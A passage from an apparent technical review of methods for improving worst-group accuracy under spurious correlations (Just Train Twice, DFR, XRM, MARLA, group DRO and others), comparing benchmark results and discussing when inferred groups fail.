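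Partial membership helps when the attribute classifier is confident about clear pictures and unsure only about ambiguous ones. Suppose instead that it gives the correct background a probability of 95% for every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set. Hard assignments would then contain no errors. With partial membership, the 1,057 waterbirds on water would add 0.05 each to the land group, or about 53 in total, and the 56 waterbirds on land would add 0.95 each, also about 53. Half of the rare group's weight would therefore come from pictures of waterbirds on water.

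### Three uses for a small labelled set

A developer with group labels for a small held-out set can use them to choose settings, to predict the missing labels or to refit the classifier. Just Train Twice and AFR use the labels only to choose settings. PG-DRO and Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA, 2022) use them to predict the missing labels. SSA trains a separate network on both labelled and unlabelled examples to predict the group, then trains the final classifier on the predicted groups. BARACK (2021), by Sohoni and colleagues, also extends a small set of group labels to the rest of the training data.

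DFR uses the labels to refit the last layer. At about the same time, Nguyen and colleagues developed a similar method called Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits. It refits the last layer with group DRO on half of the labelled set and chooses settings on the other half.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when group labels are available for all, 10% or 5% of the standard validation set.

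| Method | Use of the labels | Waterbirds: all / 10% / 5% | CelebA: all / 10% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% / 86.9% / 76.0% | 81.1% / 81.1% / 82.2% |
| SSA | Predicting groups | 89.0% / 88.9% / 87.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% / 86.7% |
| PG-DRO | Predicting groups | 91.0% / 90.3% / 89.2% | 90.0% / 90.6% / 89.4% |
| Independent splits | Refitting the last layer | 90.9% / 88.2% / 87.8% | 88.5% / 87.6% / 87.3% |

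Using the labels to predict groups or to refit the model raised worst-group accuracy more than using them to choose settings. PG-DRO has the highest score in every column, though its lead over SSA is often about a point, and the figures come from several papers. Predicting the attribute has an advantage when labels are very scarce, because every labelled picture shows either land or water, so all 60 images in the smallest Waterbirds sets help train the attribute classifier. Only about seven of them are likely to be waterbirds on land, and independent splits refits on only about half of those.

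Refitting takes much less compute than SSA or PG-DRO. Once the network's features have been computed, fitting a new last layer can take less than a minute, while the other two methods train a separate attribute classifier and then a whole new network. Refitting also did slightly better than SSA on the two text datasets. With the full validation sets, independent splits reached 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments, compared with 76.6% and 69.9% for SSA.

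Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using group labels to improve the model, not just to tune it. That advice can fail when labels are extremely scarce. Qiu and colleagues tested DFR and AFR with group labels for only five Waterbirds validation images. DFR overfitted to them and did worse than ERM, while AFR achieved nearly its full improvement. However, AFR improved on ERM at every value of γ from 0 to 30 on Waterbirds, so even a poor choice would have done little harm, and the result doesn't show that five images are enough to choose settings well. On CelebA, where AFR's weights work less well, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

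### Why refitting needs examples the network has not seen

Three studies bear on whether a developer who already has group labels for the training data should collect more for a held-out set. They compared refitting the last layer on examples the network had already trained on with refitting it on new ones, using true group labels in both cases. The table gives worst-group accuracy. For independent splits, Nguyen and colleagues set aside 30% of the training data for the refit.

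| Method | Waterbirds: seen | Waterbirds: new | CelebA: seen | CelebA: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 90.2% | 92.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| Independent splits | 75.2% | 89.6% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| ProME | 73.8% | 92.5% | 87.6% | 89.4% |

New examples gave better results in every comparison. If a network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, its features separate them from the landbirds better than they separate new pictures of the same kind. A linear classifier fitted to the memorised pictures has few mistakes to learn from, and what it learns may not apply to the test set. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features and found that the rare groups' features shifted between training and test pictures, but not between held-out and test pictures.

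The training and validation sets also differ in how many rare examples they contain. Wang and colleagues, who developed ProME, attribute their large gap on Waterbirds to the small number of rare training examples. In their tests on coloured digits, the gap nearly disappeared as the smallest group grew. The Waterbirds validation set contains over 130 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so the improvement there partly reflects a larger sample. On CelebA, however, the validation set has only 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. Refitting on the validation set still worked better in both studies that used it, which suggests that new examples matter in themselves.

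In another test that supports the same conclusion, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups from the data used to train the features, then used those examples to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, although the labelled training data was the same. On Waterbirds, it hardly changed (89.9%, compared with 90.2%).

The size of the gap differs between studies. On Waterbirds, it is under 3 points for DFR but almost 19 for ProME. One possible reason is that Kirichenko and colleagues also tuned the weight of each class when they refit DFR on training data. A developer who has group labels for the training set can avoid the problem by setting some of the data aside before training. Nguyen and colleagues got 89.6% on Waterbirds by setting aside 30% of the training set, but only 83.5% by setting aside 10%, which contains about six waterbirds on land.

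### How much better inference adds after a refit

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the method of inferring groups still matters once a developer refits the last layer on labelled data. ProME's first stage splits the training data in half by margin (how clearly an example resembles its own class) and penalizes differences between the halves. Wang and colleagues changed one part of this stage at a time on Waterbirds and kept the refit the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs.

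| First stage | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: margins from the same training run | 78.9% ± 3.6 | 90.3% ± 1.8 |
| Losses instead of margins | 81.2% ± 1.1 | 91.6% ± 1.2 |
| Margins from a separate, fixed network | 69.0% ± 3.4 | 90.6% ± 1.0 |
| No penalty for differences between the halves | 73.0% ± 1.0 | 90.7% ± 1.7 |

The four versions differ by 12.2 points before the refit and by 1.25 points afterwards, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The standard version has the lowest final score. The version without a penalty ends up as accurate as the others, although it doesn't use the inferred halves to make training more robust. In a shorter experiment on CivilComments, the difference shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3.

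The findings behind DFR explain why this can happen. If all four networks have learned to recognise birds but weight the background differently, their worst-group accuracies will differ until a refit on balanced data corrects the weights. This outcome is especially likely on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% by fitting a last layer to the features of an ImageNet network that had never trained on the dataset. The same approach reached only 73.1% on CelebA, so differences in training could matter more there.

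Another comparison in the same paper had the opposite result. On Waterbirds, refitting with margin-based groups gave 90.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.8% for groups based on an ERM model's losses. But the margin-based version also used true group labels from the training set to compute its class averages, so the 3.5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of better inference.

Some of ProME's final accuracy comes from refitting several checkpoints of the network and choosing among them. On CelebA, a single checkpoint reached 86.9%, while the best of a random selection reached 89.9%. ProME's largest lead over DFR is on CivilComments, where it scored 78.7% against DFR's published 70.1%. The choice of groups probably doesn't explain that lead either, since the four versions finished within 0.3 points of one another on that dataset.

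For a developer who has group-labelled held-out data, these results favour refitting an ordinary ERM network first and improving group inference only if the refit falls short. Without such data, the developer would have to use the classifier without refitting it. Before refitting, the choice of first stage changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by as much as 12 points.

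## How much of the gain from true group labels was recovered

Worst-group accuracies are hard to compare across datasets, because some datasets leave much more room for improvement than others. A common yardstick is the share of the gap recovered, which divides a method's gain over ERM by the gain from group DRO with the true groups:

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}{A_{\text{group DRO}} - A_{\text{ERM}}}$$

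Here *A* is worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for Just Train Twice and 91.4% for group DRO. Just Train Twice recovered 14.1 of the 18.8 points, or 75%. A negative share means a method did worse than ERM, and a share above 100% means it beat group DRO.

### Shares by method and dataset

The table starts with the method that uses group labels the most. For the last column, accuracies are averaged over the four datasets before dividing, so that a dataset with a tiny gap cannot dominate the result.

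| Group labels the method uses | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, to refit the last layer | DFR | 109% | 99% | 75% | 101% | 98% |
| Validation, to choose settings | CVaR DRO | 18% | 41% | 1% | 25% | 29% |
| Validation, to choose settings | Learning from Failure | 29% | 72% | 23% | 11% | 47% |
| Validation, to choose settings | Just Train Twice, original study | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% | 78% |
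| Validation, to choose settings | Just Train Twice, retuned | 6% | −57% | −1% | 76% | 9% |
| None | GEORGE | 47% | 27% | – | – | – |
| None | GEORGE, pretrained features | – | 96% | – | – | – |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 108% | 102% | 76% | 76% | 99% |
| None | Just Train Twice, 12-dataset benchmark | 22% | −30% | −14% | −165% | −36% |
| None | Diverse prototypical ensembles | 231% | 77% | 30% | 91% | 96% |
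| None | MARLA | 221% | 80% | 34% | 114% | 100% |

Most rows use ERM and group DRO results from the same study as the method. The DFR row combines ERM and DFR results from Kirichenko and colleagues with the group DRO results that Liu and colleagues list. The last three rows use ERM results from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, and that benchmark's group DRO results for true groups, which *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes.

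Liu and colleagues say that Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap, which is the unweighted average of the shares it closes on four datasets. The share is highest on CivilComments, where the error set did little more than balance the classes, and lowest on MultiNLI, where the error set isolated the worst group poorly.

Sohoni and colleagues instead report that GEORGE cut worst-group error by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with true groups. Both figures average the relative cuts on four datasets, including the skin lesions, where neither method helped. On CelebA, GEORGE cut the error from 59.7% to 46.3%, while true groups cut it to 10.7%. GEORGE recovered 62% of the gain from true groups on the digits with few eights, and the two averages imply that it recovered about 47% on Waterbirds.

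### Why Just Train Twice drops from 78% to 9%

The row marked "retuned" comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who searched more widely for good settings than Liu and colleagues had. Averaged over the four datasets, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice was 74.1%, about three points lower than in the original study. The accuracy of ERM rose by twelve points, from 61.3% to 73.5%. Tuning ERM more thoroughly therefore produced most of the gain that Liu and colleagues had measured.

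On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored 85.6%, close to the 86.7% originally reported, but ERM reached 85.5%. On CelebA, Just Train Twice scored 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, below ERM's 79.7%. It kept a large advantage over ERM only on CivilComments.

The baseline's score also depends on which labels were used to tune it. The XRM row compares XRM, which uses no group labels, with ERM tuned by worst-class accuracy. This is a fair comparison for a developer who has no group labels. If the developer could tune ERM on true validation groups, the share of the gain that XRM recovered on MultiNLI would fall from 76% to 7%. On CivilComments, ERM tuned this way scored 74.0%, slightly above group DRO with human labels (73.8%) and XRM (72.2%), so training on the true labels added nothing there beyond their use in choosing settings.

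### Results that change between papers

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in Liu and colleagues' table, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' study, 86.5% in Pezeshki and colleagues' and 78.6% in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Which of these figures is used as the reference can change the share of the gain recovered more than the choice of method does. For example, MARLA scored 90.1%, against 69.1% for ERM, so it recovered 94% of the gain if the reference is 91.4%, 121% if it is 86.5% and 221% if it is 78.6%. The benchmark's small search over settings may partly explain its low figure.

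Later papers also misreport earlier results. Pezeshki and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 64.3% for Just Train Twice and 69.5% for ERM on CivilComments and mark both as original numbers, but the original paper has 69.3% and 57.4%. The average accuracies differ as well (83.3% instead of 91.1% for Just Train Twice), so the listed numbers probably come from another run. With the listed numbers, the share of the gain that Just Train Twice recovered would be negative instead of 95%.

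In the same table, EIIL reaches 77.8% on CelebA when tuned on validation groups and 41.7% without group labels. The 83.3% in that column is for a different method, Learning to Split.

Results can differ even more when a published method is rerun. Ghaznavi and colleagues reported 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA for EVaLS without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues got 80.7% and 58.3% when they ran it for their comparison with MARLA. They say they chose settings by worst-class accuracy in this comparison. If they also did this for EVaLS, they replaced its own selection rule, which uses inferred environments and is half of the method.

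### What balancing the classes achieves

A method that infers groups should at least beat one that only balances the classes, because class labels are always available. The simplest way to balance classes is to sample training examples so that each class appears equally often. Two studies compared this with Just Train Twice, and the table gives average worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Four benchmarks, tuned on true validation groups | Twelve datasets, no group labels |
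|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 60.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 64.3% |
| Subsampling to equal true groups | 78.8% | – |
| Group DRO, true groups | 80.5% | – |

The first column is from Idrissi and colleagues. Class-balanced sampling recovered 37% of their gap, compared with 9% for Just Train Twice, and took about half as long per pass through the data, but the two methods' accuracies did not differ significantly on any of the four datasets. Balancing the classes by discarding examples did much worse, averaging 69.6%, probably because it can discard much of a rare group.

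In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which supplies the second column, Just Train Twice beat ERM mainly on three medical datasets with imbalanced classes. It gained a total of 30 points on those three and lost about 27 on the other nine. Class-balanced sampling gained a total of about 40 points on the same three datasets. Group DRO with classes as the groups averaged 64.5%, and refitting only the classifier on class-balanced data averaged 66.1%.

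XRM's groups recovered about 99% of the gain from human group labels, while using the classes as groups recovered about 23%. Pezeshki and colleagues trained group DRO with all three kinds of groups. Average worst-group accuracy on the four standard benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 67.7% with class groups, 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human labels. (The paper's text gives 80.6% for human labels, but the table's entries average 80.5%.) Since the training method was the same, most of the difference between class groups and XRM's groups must come from the groups themselves and from using them to choose settings.

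With simpler training methods, the accuracy from XRM's groups was less close to the accuracy from human-labeled groups. With reweighting, average worst-group accuracy was 76.4% for XRM's groups and 78.7% for human-labeled ones. With subsampling, the averages were 68.9% and 73.6%, and the gap varied widely between datasets. On CivilComments, XRM's groups gave 44.6% and human-labeled groups 71.1%, but on MultiNLI, XRM's groups gave 72.0% and human-labeled groups 52.4%.

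Pezeshki and colleagues report that group DRO averaged 78.1% worst-group accuracy across their seven datasets with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human labels. That lead comes entirely from a dataset of coloured digits, on which group DRO scored 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with human labels. On the other six datasets, human labels were about half a point better on average.

They also tested XRM on DomainBed, a collection of datasets in which the test images come from an environment that is missing from training. They trained with CORAL, a method that makes features similarly distributed across environments. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy in the worst test environment was 46.7% for ERM, 49.3% for CORAL with human-labelled environments and 49.4% for CORAL with environments inferred by XRM. XRM therefore recovered the whole gain from human labels, though that gain was only 2.6 points.

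### Results above group DRO

Shares above 100% are possible because group DRO targets the groups' losses on the training data, which doesn't guarantee the highest worst-group accuracy on new data.

Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling to equal groups beat group DRO on CivilComments (71.8% vs. 69.9%) and on Waterbirds, where it kept only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Subsampling did much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI (68.9% vs. 78.0%), where it kept about 9,100 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. They suggest that negation words are too mild a shortcut to justify such strong balancing, since only about 7% of the training pairs contain one. Group DRO can correct for these words without discarding most of the data.

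Park and colleagues try to improve on group DRO by also changing the features. Their method, SCER, uses true group labels and computes the average feature vector of each group. Differences between groups of the same class give a spurious direction, such as land versus water. Differences between classes with the same attribute give a core direction, such as waterbird versus landbird. SCER then minimizes

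$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{s}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{c}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$$

where the last two losses measure how strongly the classifier relies on each direction, and the λs set their importance. Park and colleagues prove that, in their model of the data and in the usual case where the shortcut hurts rare groups, the worst-group error is

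$$E = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The error therefore falls if the classifier relies less on the background or more on the bird.

SCER beat group DRO on all six datasets in the main comparisons, but a weak baseline inflated some of its leads. On Waterbirds, SCER scored 91.2% against the benchmark's 78.6% for group DRO, whereas Liu and colleagues list group DRO at 91.4%. On MultiNLI, SCER's 76.8% is below the 78.0% that Idrissi and colleagues got from group DRO. The CelebA result is more convincing because SCER reached 91.4%, while the four studies with different group DRO results on Waterbirds reported 86.9% to 89.0% for group DRO on CelebA.

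A test on coloured digits avoids the problem of different baselines. When the colour shortcut had a strength of 95%, plain group DRO (both λs set to zero) scored 70.7%, and adding the two terms raised this to 72.8%. At a strength of 99%, group DRO scored 38.7% and SCER 56.0%, so group DRO was furthest from the best achievable result when the rare groups were smallest.

A better training method can also help when the groups are inferred. On another version of the coloured digits, Park and colleagues inferred the groups with EIIL and then trained with either group DRO or SCER. Average accuracy was 68.2% with group DRO and 72.6% with SCER, although the standard deviations were 7.0 and 5.5 points.

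Wang and colleagues report 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for ProME, slightly above the group DRO results that Liu and colleagues list. Because ProME also refits its last layer on group-labelled data, these results don't show that inferred groups are better than true ones.

### Recent results without group labels

Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA, their 2026 method, with other methods that had no group labels for training or validation. One of these, diverse prototypical ensembles (DPE), represents each class by several prototypes to capture hidden subgroups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The class-balanced results come from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, as do the group DRO results, which are again as quoted by Park and colleagues.

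| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| DPE | 91.0% | 81.9% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 78.0% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 70.6% | 78.6% |

DPE and MARLA beat class balancing on every dataset. Their averages match group DRO's because group DRO's result on Waterbirds is unusually low, which offsets their deficits on other datasets. On CelebA and MultiNLI, both are more than six points behind training on true groups. If group DRO's Waterbirds result were the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues list, its average would be 81.8%, and MARLA would have recovered 82% of the gain from true group labels over the four datasets.

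Tuning MARLA on true validation groups raised its average by only one point, to 79.6%. The largest gain was on CelebA, from 82.8% to 85.0%.

Some of MARLA's improvement may come from the limit on how its last layer can change, rather than from better group inference. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

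Results on CheXpert also show why gains over ERM should be checked against class balancing. Class-balanced sampling scored 74.3% there in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, close to MARLA's 75.3% and far above ERM's 41.7%. MARLA also raised worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 94.2% on a registry of heart patients and from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records. Gourabathina and colleagues give no group DRO results for these two datasets in their main comparisons, so the share of the gain from true group labels that MARLA recovered on them is unknown.

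### The cost in average accuracy

The table shows how worst-group and average accuracy changed relative to ERM, in percentage points, in the results of Liu and colleagues.

| Change from ERM | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, worst group | +14.1 | +33.9 | +4.7 | +11.9 | +16.2 |
| Just Train Twice, average | −4.0 | −7.6 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
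| Group DRO, worst group | +18.8 | +41.7 | +9.8 | +12.5 | +20.7 |
| Group DRO, average | −3.8 | −2.7 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −2.8 |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy less than group DRO did and lowered average accuracy more. Out of 1,000 CelebA faces, ERM misclassifies about 44 and Just Train Twice about 120. Eight or nine of the 1,000 are blond men, the worst group, and Just Train Twice makes about three fewer mistakes on them. Whether that is worth 76 extra mistakes overall depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

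GEORGE reduced average accuracy less on CelebA, from 95.7% to 94.6%. With pretrained features, it recovered nearly all of the gain in worst-group accuracy from true group labels, but average accuracy fell to 91.5%. On the skin lesions, overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927, with no real improvement for the difficult lesions.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on whether the test results are weighted to match the training mixture, because the test set contains a much larger share of the rare groups than the training set does. Sohoni and colleagues apply this weighting and report an average of 97.3% for ERM, the same figure that Liu and colleagues report. Pezeshki and colleagues report 83.5% for ERM and 89.3% for XRM. Without the weighting, better accuracy on rare groups raises the average directly and hides any loss of accuracy on common groups. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the difference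 in group shares matters less, XRM lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 91.4% and from 82.1% to 75.8%, respectively.

The choice of ERM model can also hide a drop in average accuracy. On CivilComments, MARLA's average accuracy is 91.4%, six points above the 85.4% listed for an ERM model with a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%. Another comparison in the same paper lists an ERM model with a worst-group accuracy of 48.0% and an average of 92.3%, about one point above MARLA's. On CelebA, MARLA's average is 95.2%, close to ERM's 95.0%, while DPE's is 89.8% for a similar worst-group result. On CheXpert, MARLA's average is 79.6%, nine points below ERM's.

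## When inferred groups miss the failure or make it worse

On benchmarks built around one known shortcut, the best methods recovered most of the gain from true group labels. In other settings, using inferred groups has had no effect or has made the classifier worse. Poor tuning and noisy data explain some of these failures, but one other kind of failure is possible with any algorithm.

### Identical data, opposite corrections

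A method that infers groups from a model's mistakes has to assume that the model relied on the wrong feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can confirm this from inputs and class labels alone. In its example, coloured digits belong to two classes. A digit's shape matches its class label in 75% of the training pictures and its colour in 85%, independently of each other.

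| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares, each with half of the data from one environment and half from another:

- Shape is the stable feature. It determines the label in both environments, with 25% random errors. The colour follows the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
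- Colour is the stable feature. It determines the label in both environments, with 15% random errors. The shape follows the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

A classifier meant for new environments should use the shape in one case and the colour in the other. Environment labels would show which case applies, because the stable feature matches the class label equally often in both environments. Without environment labels, the datasets from the two cases are identical. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any training distribution of this kind, some other process yields the same data but has different stable features.

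They also trained networks on both versions and tested them on pictures where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

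A method without environment labels should learn the same classifier from both versions. Suppose this classifier follows the shape in a share *s* of the pictures where shape and colour disagree, and follows both where they agree. Its accuracies on the two tests are then

$$0.10 + 0.65\,s \quad \text{and} \quad 0.85 - 0.75\,s$$

which add up to 95% at most. For EIIL, an *s* of 0.88 gives 67% and 19%, close to the measured values. Whatever such a method gains on one version, it loses on the other. Invariant risk minimization, an invariant learning method, reached a total of 151% because it knew the environments.

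Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test on XRM followed by group DRO. They used four versions in two pairs, and the versions within each pair have identical training data.

| Shape / colour matches the label | Stable feature | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| 75% / 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| 85% / 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| 85% / 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helped when shape was the stable feature but lowered accuracy by up to 35 points when colour was. However, these accuracies are too high to come from one classifier per pair. On the first pair, ERM's total is 122% and XRM's is 128%, well above the 95% limit. Something besides the pooled training data must have differed between the runs, perhaps the test sets or the data used to choose settings. The direction of the results still agrees with Lin and colleagues' findings.

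### When it is safe to blame the easier feature

Pezeshki and colleagues accept that the impossibility result applies to XRM, but they argue that XRM suits problems where a developer wants the network to ignore whichever feature it learns fastest, since such features are often shortcuts.

Assuming that the easy feature is the wrong one is reasonable for Waterbirds, because water is easier to recognise than a bird's species, and a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. It would be a bad assumption for a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because colour is both the easy feature and the right one. XRM might treat oddly coloured or mislabelled tomatoes as a neglected group. A person can check the assumption by asking whether changing the feature would change the correct label. They can usually answer this for a category described in words, such as "waterbirds in a forest", but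 not for an unexplained list of examples.

Lin and colleagues suggest using other information that comes with the data, such as the time or place of each recording. Their method, ZIN, learns to assign examples to environments from this information alone. It looks for the assignment under which separate classifiers for each environment would improve most on a shared one, then penalizes features that allow such an improvement. Lin and colleagues also derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the extra information for ZIN to find the stable features in a fairly general setting.

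### Groups missing from the list

Even when the shortcut is known to be one, the list of groups may be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues, who developed MARLA, prove a result about training group DRO on all groups but one. Given at least two groups, there is always some group whose omission has one of two consequences:

- The ERM solution is already optimal for the incomplete group DRO objective.
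- Some optimal solution of the incomplete objective has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does.

The proof is short for two groups. If a developer omits group 1, group DRO minimizes the loss on group 2 alone. Unless ERM already achieves the lowest possible loss on group 2, group DRO achieves a lower one. The loss on group 1 must then be higher than with ERM, because otherwise group DRO would have a lower average loss than ERM, which by definition minimizes average loss.

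Gourabathina and colleagues stress that this is an existence result. It doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers, and it doesn't show which group will suffer or by how much. There may also be several optimal solutions, and the second consequence requires only that one of them be harmful.

They revealed one attribute at a time and measured worst-group accuracy over all the groups, including the unrevealed ones. In the CheXpert chest X-ray data, the known attribute was race or gender, and the test groups combined the two. In CivilComments, the known attribute was a single demographic identity.

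| Method | CheXpert: race | CheXpert: gender | CivilComments: Black | CivilComments: LGBTQ | CivilComments: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7% | 41.7% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced classes | 71.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| AFR | 63.9% | 63.9% | 38.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| MARLA | 73.4% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

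Group DRO with an incomplete list was far better than ERM in all five tests, so the harm the proposition allows did not show up in the overall result. But refitting the last layer on balanced classes did about as well in four of the tests, which suggests most of group DRO's gain came from correcting the class imbalance. AFR, which gives more weight to poorly predicted examples, scored about 10 points below ERM on CivilComments, although its results varied by almost 12 points between runs.

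### A heart registry where upweighting mistakes backfired

The clearest case of harm comes from GRACE, an international registry of patients hospitalised with acute coronary syndrome, in which some combinations of age and sex are rare. Gourabathina and colleagues trained classifiers without any group labels, choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, then repeated the tuning with all the validation groups known.

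| Method | Worst group, no labels | Average, no labels | Worst group, all validation groups known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.2% | 74.7% | 90.2% |
| AFR | 52.7% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| MARLA | 94.2% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice lost 26 points of worst-group accuracy and 20 of average accuracy. EVaLS and SELF, which refit the last layer on selected examples, did even worse, with worst-group accuracies of 43.0% and 46.7%.

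Tuning explains much of the damage but not all of it. Even when tuned with every validation group known, Just Train Twice stayed three points below ERM. A likely reason is that ERM's worst group was less than two points below the average. When a model has no large systematic failure, its mistakes are mostly on difficult or unusual patients, and giving those patients more weight teaches the next model little that generalizes.

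Partial labels sometimes gave worse results than no labels. Learning from Failure scored 91.3% without labels, 39.7% when only age was known and 87.5% when all groups were known. Extra information should not lower the score that much by itself, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

### Which kinds of imbalance respond

GRACE mainly has rare groups and no obvious shortcut, and this difference turns out to matter more generally. Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core features, which define the class, and an attribute *a*, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

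$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence that should decide the prediction. The second is distorted when an attribute is associated with one class in training (a spurious correlation) or is rare (attribute imbalance). The third is distorted when one class is rarer than another (class imbalance). In a fourth situation, the test data contain attributes absent from training.

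Yang and colleagues balanced the training data either when learning the features or when fitting the classifier on top of them. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

| Problem in the data | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
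| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the classifier corrects for a spurious correlation or a rare class because the features already contain the necessary information. When an attribute is rare, the problem seems to lie in the features themselves.

Six of the 12 datasets in the benchmark mix several of these problems, and the other six have only one. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the single-problem datasets when no group labels were available. The last column shows the best of the 16 alternatives to ERM, chosen after the fact, so it is optimistic.

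| Dataset | Only problem | ERM | Just Train Twice | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Living17 | Unseen attributes | 27.7% | 28.3% | 33.1% |

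On the two datasets with attribute imbalance, even the choice that happened to work best gained less than half a point, and Just Train Twice lost accuracy on both. The failure on MultiNLI can be repaired, since group DRO with the true groups reached 76.0% in the same benchmark, but the other methods had no way to find those groups without labels. MARLA later reached 69.7%, closing about a third of the gap.

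Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods make no progress on attributes unseen in training, although a few gained several points on Living17. Reweighting cannot address the problem even in principle because, as Tsirigotis and colleagues point out, it weights each group by one divided by its share of the training data, which is undefined for a group with no training examples. Better features may help. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they pretrained image networks on larger and more varied collections.

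### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Waterbirds has a single shortcut, but real pictures usually have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the car's type in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

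Li and colleagues found that methods designed to remove shortcuts, including ones that infer groups, often reduced reliance on one shortcut (the background or the object) while increasing reliance on the other. Worst-group accuracy can hide this, because the worst group is normally the one in which neither the background nor the object matches the class. They therefore measured separately how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

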